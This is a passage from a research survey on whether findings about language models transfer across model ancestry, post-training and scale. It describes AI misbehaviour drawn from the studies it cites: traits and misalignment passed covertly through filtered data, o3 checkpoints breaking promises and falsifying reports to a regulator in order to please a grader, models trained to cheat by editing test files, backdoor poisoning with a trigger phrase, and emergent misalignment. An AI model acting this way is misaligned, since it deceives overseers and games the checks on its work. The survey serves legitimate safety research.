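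The researchers measured how often the finished model chose misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to what its developers want. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered model did so 34% of the time, and the model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. Because the researchers changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of models from different companies.

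The model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the unfiltered model after post-training, though more misaligned than the 9% model. If the extra text had made its base model worse, as one would expect, then post-training must have reduced its misalignment more than the unfiltered model's. The pretraining text would then modify the effect of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests, roughly, as an explanation that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it early on.

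A researcher who tested only base models could therefore predict the wrong direction of the effect for post-trained models. But the same researchers also found that adding text about misaligned AI in other ways left models more misaligned even after post-training. The way the text is added is part of the treatment, so "more text about bad AI" describes the treatment too vaguely for the finding to be transported to other models.

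### Subliminal learning

In the experiments above, the pretraining text was obviously related to the outcome. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an effect in *Subliminal Learning* that depends on where a model's weights come from, even when the training data appear unrelated to the outcome.

"Subliminal Learning" studies distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any response that broke a strict format, so only numbers remained. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. The student named owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher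 that had no instruction about owls.

The same thing happened with other animals and with trees. A student could also pick up misalignment from number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and seemed harmless, but students trained on it still became misaligned.

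Cloud and colleagues then varied the pairing of teacher and student. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preference through numbers to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Most pairs of different GPT models also failed to transmit traits, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass them to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The treatment was always training on a teacher's numbers, and its effect depended on whether the teacher and student came from the same checkpoint.

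In these comparisons, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 differ in size, architecture, data and post-training as well as ancestry. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) varied the initial weights directly, in much smaller networks. The teachers recognised handwritten digits, and the students learned only from the teachers' responses to random noise. A student with the same initial weights as its teacher could still learn to recognise digits. As the initial weights gradually changed, the student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the similarity between its internal activations and the teacher's.

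### Why shared weights matter

A toy example shows how numbers could carry a preference. Suppose that a model's preference for owls depends on a weight *a*, and the numbers it produces depend on *a* + *b*. Making the teacher like owls raises *a* by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. A student with the same structure is then trained to match the numbers. Because the numbers don't reveal which weight changed in the teacher, training raises *a* and *b* by half each, and the student also picks up half of the preference for owls. In a student with a different history, the numbers might depend on *b* + *c* instead, and it could match them perfectly without changing *a*.

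Cloud and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a student that takes one very small training step. A simplified version, for squared error, is as follows. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

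Δ_student = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · Δ_student = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher's change affected the output, the student moves towards the teacher. If the student has different starting weights, a different table, K, replaces the first J, so the overlap is no longer a square and can have either sign.

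The theorem explains why ancestry might matter, but it does not fully explain the owl experiment. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and a teacher whose preference for owls comes only from its prompt has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. *Nature* published the study in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

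### How much depends on a shared start

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a teacher model's trait does not always pass to a student, even when both start from the same weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called rank controls the size of the addition. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, even though teacher and student were the same model.

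The student also had to see similar text in training and testing. At rank 32, removing the system prompt during the test reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual words and found that most of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The student seemed to have attached the preference to that word. Nief and colleagues' title may be too general, because Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

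Shared initial weights don't seem to be necessary either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the initial weights, data, data order, size and architecture of base models, and found that traits could pass between models that did not share these features. This contradicts Cloud and colleagues' original summary, which said that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model.

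But a feature can modify an effect without being necessary for it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits passed much more weakly between different models than within the same model. Choosing training examples to suit the student strengthened the transfer in all six combinations of model and trait tested. Overall, the evidence suggests that shared ancestry usually strengthens transfer, though how much also depends on the training method, the prompt and the trait.

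*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studied distillation from teacher models trained not to rely on misleading correlations. It found that ordinary distillation often failed to pass this improvement on to the student, and that starting the student from the teacher's weights helped. This is weaker evidence about ancestry, because such a student has already inherited some of the improvement before distillation begins.

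### Why behavioural tests would miss it

Ordinary tests may not show which student models will pick up a teacher's trait. Suppose two models have the same benchmark scores, refuse the same requests and mention owls equally often, but only one was trained from the same initial weights as the teacher. Training both on numbers the teacher generated may pass the trait only to that model.

Testing each student more thoroughly would not necessarily help, because ancestry is a relation between two models. Qwen2.5 did not pick up the preference of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, but it can pick up preferences from a Qwen2.5 teacher. No score for Qwen2.5 alone, such as a measure of how easily it picks up preferences, could account for both results. The units in such a study are therefore pairs of models, and researchers have to record the modifier for each pair.

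Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the hidden traits in the training data by inspecting it by hand, asking language models to classify it, and showing it to a model as examples in its prompt. None of these methods reliably found the traits, so a developer who checks the data and sees only numbers has not ruled out an effect.

This is consistent with the diagram in which a finished model screens off its own history. Given the exact weights of the student and the numbers in its training data, the result does not depend on who trained the teacher. Knowing the teacher's ancestry is useful because it indicates how those numbers relate to those weights, which no one can see directly.

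A company may train a new model on the filtered outputs of an old one when both come from the same checkpoint. A study in which teacher and student came from different families contains no pairs like this, so overlap fails. A company that relied on the study could wrongly conclude that filtering is enough. Researchers would have to test pairs with a common ancestor before the company could use the result.

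### What researchers would have to measure

A complete description of pretraining data is too detailed to adjust for. König and colleagues note that the proportions of different sources alone can run to thousands of numbers, far more than there are well-documented models. Researchers therefore have to choose the parts of the data that are likely to matter for a particular treatment. For fine-tuning on maths problems, that might be the amount of similar maths in pretraining. For training against misalignment, it would include the number of documents about AI and their tone.

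Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is easier to define but often unknown to outsiders. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* examined 30 models and found that developers had reported the overlap for only nine. Four of the nine had openly licensed training data that anyone could check, and the developers of the other five published their methods and statistics. Even a complete list of leaked questions would not reveal training on similar ones. The ARC and HellaSwag results suggest a rough test for such training, which compares a model's score on multiple-choice questions with its score on the same questions without listed options. A large gap might indicate training on the multiple-choice format, but the test requires access to the probabilities the model gives each answer.

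To establish whether two models share ancestry, researchers need a record of which checkpoint each came from. Outsiders can sometimes infer this for open models by comparing weights, since a lightly fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those it started with. For closed models they depend on the developer to disclose it, so Cloud and colleagues could say only that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably share a checkpoint. Where a developer offers fine-tuning, researchers could also try to pass a harmless preference from one model to the other. Success would suggest common ancestry without proving it. Failure would be only weak evidence against it, because even two copies of the same model can fail to pass on a trait at the wrong LoRA rank.

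## Post-training method and amount

A base model and the post-trained model built from it have the same architecture, size and pretraining data, so if a treatment affects them differently, post-training must be responsible. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for seven pairs of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. It then examines whether post-training modified the effects in the same way in every pair.

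### Persona effects before and after post-training

Researchers who use language models to imitate survey respondents often put a persona in the prompt, such as "You accept moderate risk." In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a model read a persona and a question and chose answer A or B. The treatment was a change in one attribute of the persona, for example from low to high risk tolerance. The outcome was the log odds of answer A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The experiment covered 57 attributes, from age and religion to exercise habits, and three types of question: opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour.

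Let x be an attribute's effect in the base model and y its effect after post-training. A gain, g, is a multiplier that predicts y from x:

ŷ = g x

If a change in risk tolerance moves the log odds by 0.5 in the base model and by 1 after post-training, the gain is 2. The simplest possibility is that every attribute has the same gain, so that post-training makes the model more or less responsive to personas in general. Zhou and colleagues call this shared scaling. They compared it with a separate gain for each combination of attribute and question type, 171 in all. They fitted both versions on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, using the score

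Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared effects)

Predicting no effect for every attribute scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. A "point" is one hundredth.

Post-training multiplied the average size of persona effects by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model, and changed some effects more than others. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 effects but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question. Using separate multipliers for different effects predicted the new questions better than using a single multiplier, by 3.1 points in Olmo 3 and 1.3 points in Qwen2.5. In the other five model pairs, the difference was not significant in the strictest test. Even in Olmo 3, separate multipliers reduced the typical prediction error by only about 4%, so a single multiplier captured most of what they could predict.

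### Borrowing gains from another model

If post-training modified persona effects in the same way everywhere, researchers could learn the gains from one pair of base and post-trained models and use them for another. Zhou and colleagues tried this from each of their seven pairs to each of the other six, for 42 transfers in all. Each time, they applied the gains to the effects in the target pair's base model to predict the effects after post-training.

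| Method | Prediction | Fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | g x | One gain |
| Borrowed gains, one amplitude | β g(source) x | One multiplier, β |
| Borrowed gains, two parameters | (u + v g(source)) x | Two numbers, u and v |
| Refitting | g(target) x | All 171 gains |

Shared scaling takes nothing from the source model, so it shows how well researchers can do with the target's data alone. Borrowed gains with one amplitude predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of the 42 directions, and significantly worse in 29. With two parameters, no direction differed significantly from shared scaling, and the median improvement was 0.03 points. (When Qwen2.5 ran at lower numerical precision, one direction was significantly better.)

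Olmo 3 is the clearest case. Its own refitted gains beat shared scaling by 3.1 points, but gains borrowed from the other six pairs did 1.8 points worse than shared scaling on average with one amplitude, and only 0.19 points better with two parameters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". Their evidence is weaker for targets such as Llama 3.1, whose own gains hardly improved on shared scaling and so left little for borrowed gains to predict.

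Borrowed gains can look much better than they are unless they are compared with shared scaling. In the following example, adapted from one in the paper, two attributes each have an effect of 1 in the target's base model, so each attribute's effect after post-training equals its gain.

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect in the target | 1.80 | 2.20 | |
| Gain in the source | 1.10 | 0.90 | |
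| Source gain × fitted amplitude of 1.96 | 2.16 | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| One shared gain of 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.99 |

The source gains put the two attributes in the wrong order, yet the adjusted prediction scores 0.96. This success comes entirely from calibration, the amplitude of 1.96 fitted on the target. A single number with no source pattern does better. The version with two parameters can ignore the source by setting v to zero, so its lack of losses does not show that anything carried over.

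Calibration also requires running the treatment on the target, which a transport formula is meant to avoid. This is easy for a persona prompt but may be impossible for a fine-tuning method. Shared scaling also needs the target's base model, which outsiders do not have if the model is closed. When Zhou and colleagues transferred effects directly from one post-trained model to another, without using base models, the median Q² was 0.47. Scaling each target's own base effects gave 0.62 to 0.79.

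Gains did not transfer well enough to be useful even between two models with the same base. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from Llama-3.1-8B, but the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Tülu and Meta post-trained Llama. Using either model's gains for the other had no significant advantage over shared scaling. The borrowed gains did predict better than the same gains shuffled at random among the attributes, so they held some information about the other model.

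### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

For three of the model families, Zhou and colleagues could also test shared scaling between stages of post-training. Each family went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. For supervised fine-tuning, shared scaling had 63% to 97% as much error as predicting no change, compared with only 22% to 31% for DPO. DPO therefore changed the models' responsiveness to personas fairly evenly, while supervised fine-tuning changed some effects much more than others.

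In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed the effects by similar amounts overall, but a single multiplier removed 73% of the error for DPO and only 3% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO made the average effect 80% larger. These results do not fit the possible explanation that a single multiplier works better for DPO because DPO changes the effects less, and small changes are easier to approximate.

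Someone who has measured persona effects before DPO might therefore need only a small sample afterwards to update all of them. After supervised fine-tuning, they would have to check each attribute separately. But the evidence comes from three model families that the Allen Institute for AI post-trained, and DPO was the second stage in all of them, so the even change across attributes could be typical of DPO or of any later stage. Researchers could test this by giving some copies of a model a second round of supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO.

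### Gains under a reworded prompt

The gains also depended on how the prompt presented the persona, although the models' weights stayed the same. The original prompts referred to the model as "you", while one reworded version described a "respondent" in the third person. In all six pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested after a change of wording, refitted gains predicted better than the old gains with a new amplitude. In Olmo 3, Tülu and Llama 3.1, the old gains predicted worse than shared scaling.

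Other changes did less harm. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old gains still outperformed shared scaling in four of the six pairs. Gains for 16 psychological and emotional attributes also transferred usefully between personas from different countries.

Comparing the gains without subtracting their average would have hidden the damage from rewording. The correlations between the old and new gains were 0.97 to 0.99 before the average was subtracted and 0.15 to 0.63 after. The first set was high mostly because nearly all the gains were positive, so it gives little evidence of whether the same attributes had large gains under both prompts.

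Zhou and colleagues also measured how much new data an update needs. With eight questions per attribute, adjusting the old gains with two parameters usually worked better than estimating new ones. With 64 questions per attribute, the new estimates were better in all 12 settings, as long as the method penalised extreme values. Using 64 questions takes about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models. Pulling the new estimates towards the old gains was not detectably better than pulling them towards a single shared gain.

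### The same treatment at successive checkpoints

Models can also differ in how much of one type of post-training they have had. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same treatment at successive checkpoints of a single reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run included no safety training.

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores the model's outputs. A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the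 task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other's, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

The treatment is the switch from one set of beliefs to the other, and its effect is the difference in behaviour between the copies. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

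| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The effect was nearly five times as large at the late checkpoint as at the early one. The difference is not an artifact of the scale used, since the switch multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The effect was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. Direct transport of the early estimate to the late checkpoint would have given a figure far too low, even though both checkpoints came from the same run.

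Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints simply absorb any document better. They used harmless preferences about code, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints and in 14 coding tests. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and also set those three against one another. On average, models sided with the grader more as training went on. The increase was large in two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain in the other two. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests that the later checkpoints were not just better at absorbing documents.

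The checkpoints share their pretraining, architecture and size, so the difference must come from the training between them. The content of that training may have changed along with its amount, for example if harder tasks came later, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of more training from the effect of different training. The comparison also covers only one run. That run had no safety training, so post-training still needs a selection node when the finding is applied to any product that has had safety training.

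### Similar training on different models

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not replicate the increase in reward-seeking. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers, as in maths and code. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after this stage.

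This was one person's course project, and a negative result is hard to interpret here. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results. They warn that a negative result in a new model may mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the setup is poor. If vigji's result is right, reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in o3 but not in Olmo 3. The two models differ in too many other ways to tell why from this comparison.

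A closer comparison comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained to cheat. Both were trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly each model followed the grader's supposed preference for one way of writing lists in code. Training to cheat increased this effect from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

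Part of this gap may come from the treatment. The invented documents were about OpenAI, which made gpt-oss-120b but not Kimi, so they were less relevant to Kimi. But Redwood's researchers had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to learn to seek reward and reasoned about reward more openly, so the same type of training may have changed gpt-oss-120b more than Kimi.

Reinforcement learning meant to improve behaviour can also vary in its effect between models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which training on realistic scenarios made a model more truthful and easier to correct, among other things. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, and the improvement extended to subjects outside the training data. Two newer models, from the Nemotron and Inkling families, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that these models had less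 room to improve and that the synthetic training data was not good enough for them. If the first explanation is right, the starting rate would be an effect modifier, as it may have been for Qwen3-4B in the sycophancy study.

### Starting rates and variety of training

A formula from evolutionary biology shows why the starting rate should matter in reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track how common a trait becomes as training proceeds. In a simple version, each training step multiplies the probability of every response by a weight w, which is larger for responses with higher reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let s be 1 for responses that show the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's rate then changes by

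Δ(rate) = Cov(w, s) / mean(w)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that w is 1.2 for responses with the trait and 1 for the others. One step takes a trait from 50% of responses to 54.5%, or from 1% to about 1.2%. A trait that never appears stays at zero, however well it would have paid.

In the paper's experiments on small language models, the equation matched the measured rates very closely. Traits became more common when they were associated with high reward and rarer when they were associated with low reward. Two developers using the same algorithm could therefore push a trait in opposite directions if one's grader tends to give higher scores to responses that show it and the other's tends to give them lower scores.

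Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The range of tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more diverse.

A hypothetical example shows why this might happen. If a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps on one type of task, a trick that works only on that type can be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the steps evenly over 1,000 types, each such trick can be rewarded at most ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still pay off in all 10,000 steps.

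*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis with a toy mathematical model, in which reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end, if the training tasks are varied enough. Neither o3 nor Olmo 3 provides a test, because nobody varied the range of tasks while holding the amount of training fixed. Task variety is therefore only a plausible effect modifier so far, but researchers would need to know whether it is one before applying a result from a narrowly trained model to a broadly trained one.

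### What to record

Many model descriptions give only a label, such as "instruction-tuned" or "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct would both count as instruction-tuned versions of the same base model, yet neither model's gains were of much use for the other. The early and late o3 checkpoints would also share any label for their training method.

The order of training stages can affect a model's behaviour, so even a full list of stages is an incomplete description of its training. Suppose that supervised fine-tuning brings the rate of some behaviour to 2%, whatever it was before, and that reinforcement learning multiplies its odds by 100. The final rate is then 67% if fine-tuning comes first and 2% if it comes last. Real stages have less regular effects, and developers often alternate between them. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions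 creates weirder minds* argues that training on different objectives in sequence can produce anything from general strategies to separate policies for separate situations, depending partly on how easily the model can tell the training environments apart. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model to show how the starting checkpoint can affect the outcome of reinforcement learning, because traits that start ahead of others tend to increase their lead.

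To judge whether a result might carry over, researchers would need to know the following about both the study models and the target.

| Characteristic | What to record |
|---|---|
| Type | The method used in each stage, and what its examples or grader favoured |
| Amount | Steps, examples and computing power in each stage, and which checkpoint the researchers tested |
| Order | The sequence of stages, including any safety training and any alternation between methods |
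| Variety | The kinds of task in each stage and the share of training each received |

The number of steps means little by itself. Samyani and Jozdien trained for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt, or 51,200 responses in total. Another developer's 100 steps might involve ten times as many responses. The labels "early" and "late" only compare checkpoints within one run, so a company could not use them to compare how much training its own model and o3 had received.

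If the treatment is applied to a finished model, this history can affect the result only through the model's weights, so the training record is useful only for what it reveals about them. Measuring the model directly may reveal more. For the promise-breaking test, a company could measure how strongly its model follows the grader on harmless matters such as quotation marks. In o3, that tendency and the effect on promise-breaking both grew during training, but no one has yet tested whether the tendency predicts the effect across different models.

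## Scale, architecture and random seed

Mytsyk and colleagues tried their sycophancy training on models of up to four billion parameters. A company whose model is a hundred times larger needs to know whether size modifies the effect. The effect might be the same at every size. It might change steadily with size, in which case researchers could extrapolate to larger models. Or it might appear only above a certain size.

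### A constant effect

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, training each configuration with three random seeds. They planted documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Planting 250 documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

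Over this range, direct transport from the smallest model to the largest would have worked, but only with the treatment defined as a number of documents. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same share in the smallest model would be about 12 documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. Earlier researchers defined the treatment as a share of the data, and under that definition model size modifies the effect a great deal.

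The paper mentions two influences that could offset each other. Larger models see more ordinary text, which might dilute the planted documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn something. If the effect is constant because these influences balance, it might not stay constant far above 13 billion parameters.

### Effects that grow or reverse

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computing power the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown grew with model size. In the largest models, it was over 7,000 when they removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) and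 about 30 when they removed whole documents.

A short calculation shows how such a trend can arise. Suppose that the error on medical text falls with computing power C as A·C⁻ᵃ for unfiltered models and as B·C⁻ᵇ for filtered ones. Setting the errors equal gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

If filtered models improve more slowly, b is smaller than a and the slowdown grows with C. If b is half of a, for example, 100 times more computing power makes the slowdown 10 times larger. Rathi and Radford found that error on medical text fell more slowly in filtered models. Researchers who know both curves can predict the effect in a larger model, as long as the curves keep their shape.

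The measured effect of filtering also depends on the outcome. Rathi and Radford wanted to use multiple-choice medical questions too, but models below 1.8 billion parameters did so badly on them, even when trained on the unfiltered data, that filtering made no measurable difference. In the largest models, filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. Someone who looked only at exam scores could have concluded that filtering has no effect in small models.

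The effect of a different kind of filter may even reverse with scale. Developers often remove low-quality text to improve a model, but this leaves less text to train on. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) concluded that when developers have plenty of computing power but little data, filters that help at small scale may eventually do worse than no filter. The term "data filtering" is therefore too broad to define a treatment whose effect researchers want to transport across sizes.

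### A threshold in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and scored the results for alignment out of 10. They measured the effect as the difference between the two copies' scores. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect with both random seeds. Three others showed one with a single seed. Schreiber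 and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker than this suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which also has 671 billion parameters, showed the effect with only one of two seeds. The figure of 200 billion for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The threshold may also depend on how long the models are trained, since misalignment appeared late, usually after the model had mostly learned the coding task. If Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped at step 20 instead of about step 40, they would probably have found misalignment only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and in one of the two Qwen3-235B runs. Longer training might have produced it in smaller models.

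The training data matter too. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became more misaligned, and the increase tended to be greater in larger models (a correlation of 0.90). The effect seems to grow steadily with size rather than appear at a threshold, although some of it may come directly from the medical training data, because the test questions are about harm and safety.

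Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, left out test questions from the same field as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5. One minus Δ is the ratio of the rates of *not* showing the behaviour, which is the scale to use under Sheps's rule when a treatment can cause an outcome but never prevent it. The table gives the average Δ for each model.

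| Model | Parameters | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The effect has no clear relationship with model size, and most of these models show a substantial effect with far fewer than 200 billion parameters. Lost ability may partly explain Ministral's figure, because fine-tuning lowered its capability scores by almost 7 points. Domingues and colleagues also say that earlier experiments, including Turner and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found the effect across model families and sizes.

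The two studies are easier to reconcile if the threshold is specific to insecure code and certain test questions. On the eight questions researchers have traditionally used, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 in Domingues and colleagues' models, which have at most 70 billion parameters. But it raised their measure of discrimination by 0.18.

Comparisons within a model family hold more of the recipe fixed, but they don't show a consistent effect of size either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with medical data in which Qwen3-32B became misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9%. In the table, however, the effect is slightly larger for the 8B model.

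### Forecasting loss and benchmark scores

Developers have the most experience extrapolating loss, a model's error in predicting text, across model sizes. Loss usually falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, which is why DeepSeek could forecast the loss of its 67-billion-parameter model from training runs that used far less compute.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on predicting task performance from loss and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. Some of the error may come from predicting scores indirectly, through loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that predicting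 benchmark scores directly was consistently more accurate than predicting a proxy measure and converting it into a score.

A score can also hide a steady trend. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. A treatment raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 60% in a small model and from 90% to 95% in a large one. The small model's overall success rate goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, a change few experiments could detect, while the large model's goes from 35% to 60%. The treatment seems to work only above a certain model size, although it improved each step in both models. Researchers who also record success on single steps could find the effect in the small model.

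This does not help if the behaviour is missing from small models. König and colleagues point out that a proxy model below the threshold at which a behaviour emerges cannot be used to study it. If small models show no effect, there may be no effect at any size, or there may be a large one just above the tested range.

Most of this work forecasts outcomes, whereas transport concerns effects. Forecasting an effect takes two forecasts, one for the model with the treatment and one for the model without it. If each is typically off by 3 points and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by about 4, which is too much to detect a 2-point effect. The errors partly cancel if both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, so it helps to make them from matched pairs of small models.

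### Parameters, computing power and capability

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the computing power used in training, or how capable the model is. These often rise together, but each is a separate candidate effect modifier.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens calculations. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing power as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Many experiments use about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, so parameters, training text and computing power all increase together. Under that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters has about 22 times as many parameters as one with 600 million, is trained on 22 times as much text and takes about 470 times as much computing power. If an effect differs between the two models, any of these three differences could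 be the cause.

To separate the effects of model size and amount of training text, researchers have to depart from the rule that links them. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The planted documents remained about as effective, so the amount of ordinary text made little difference at a fixed model size.

A model's size can be measured by its total parameters or by the parameters it uses for each token. These are the same for a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein counted total parameters. If they had counted the parameters used per token, the largest open model in their study would have been Llama-3.1-70B,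 which showed emergent misalignment with only one of two seeds, and the apparent threshold would have disappeared.

Capability depends on training data and post-training as well as size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially on tasks, and describes an approach that summarises many benchmark scores as a position on a single capability axis. Outsiders can measure capability in a closed model whose size is secret, but practice on test-like questions can inflate the scores.

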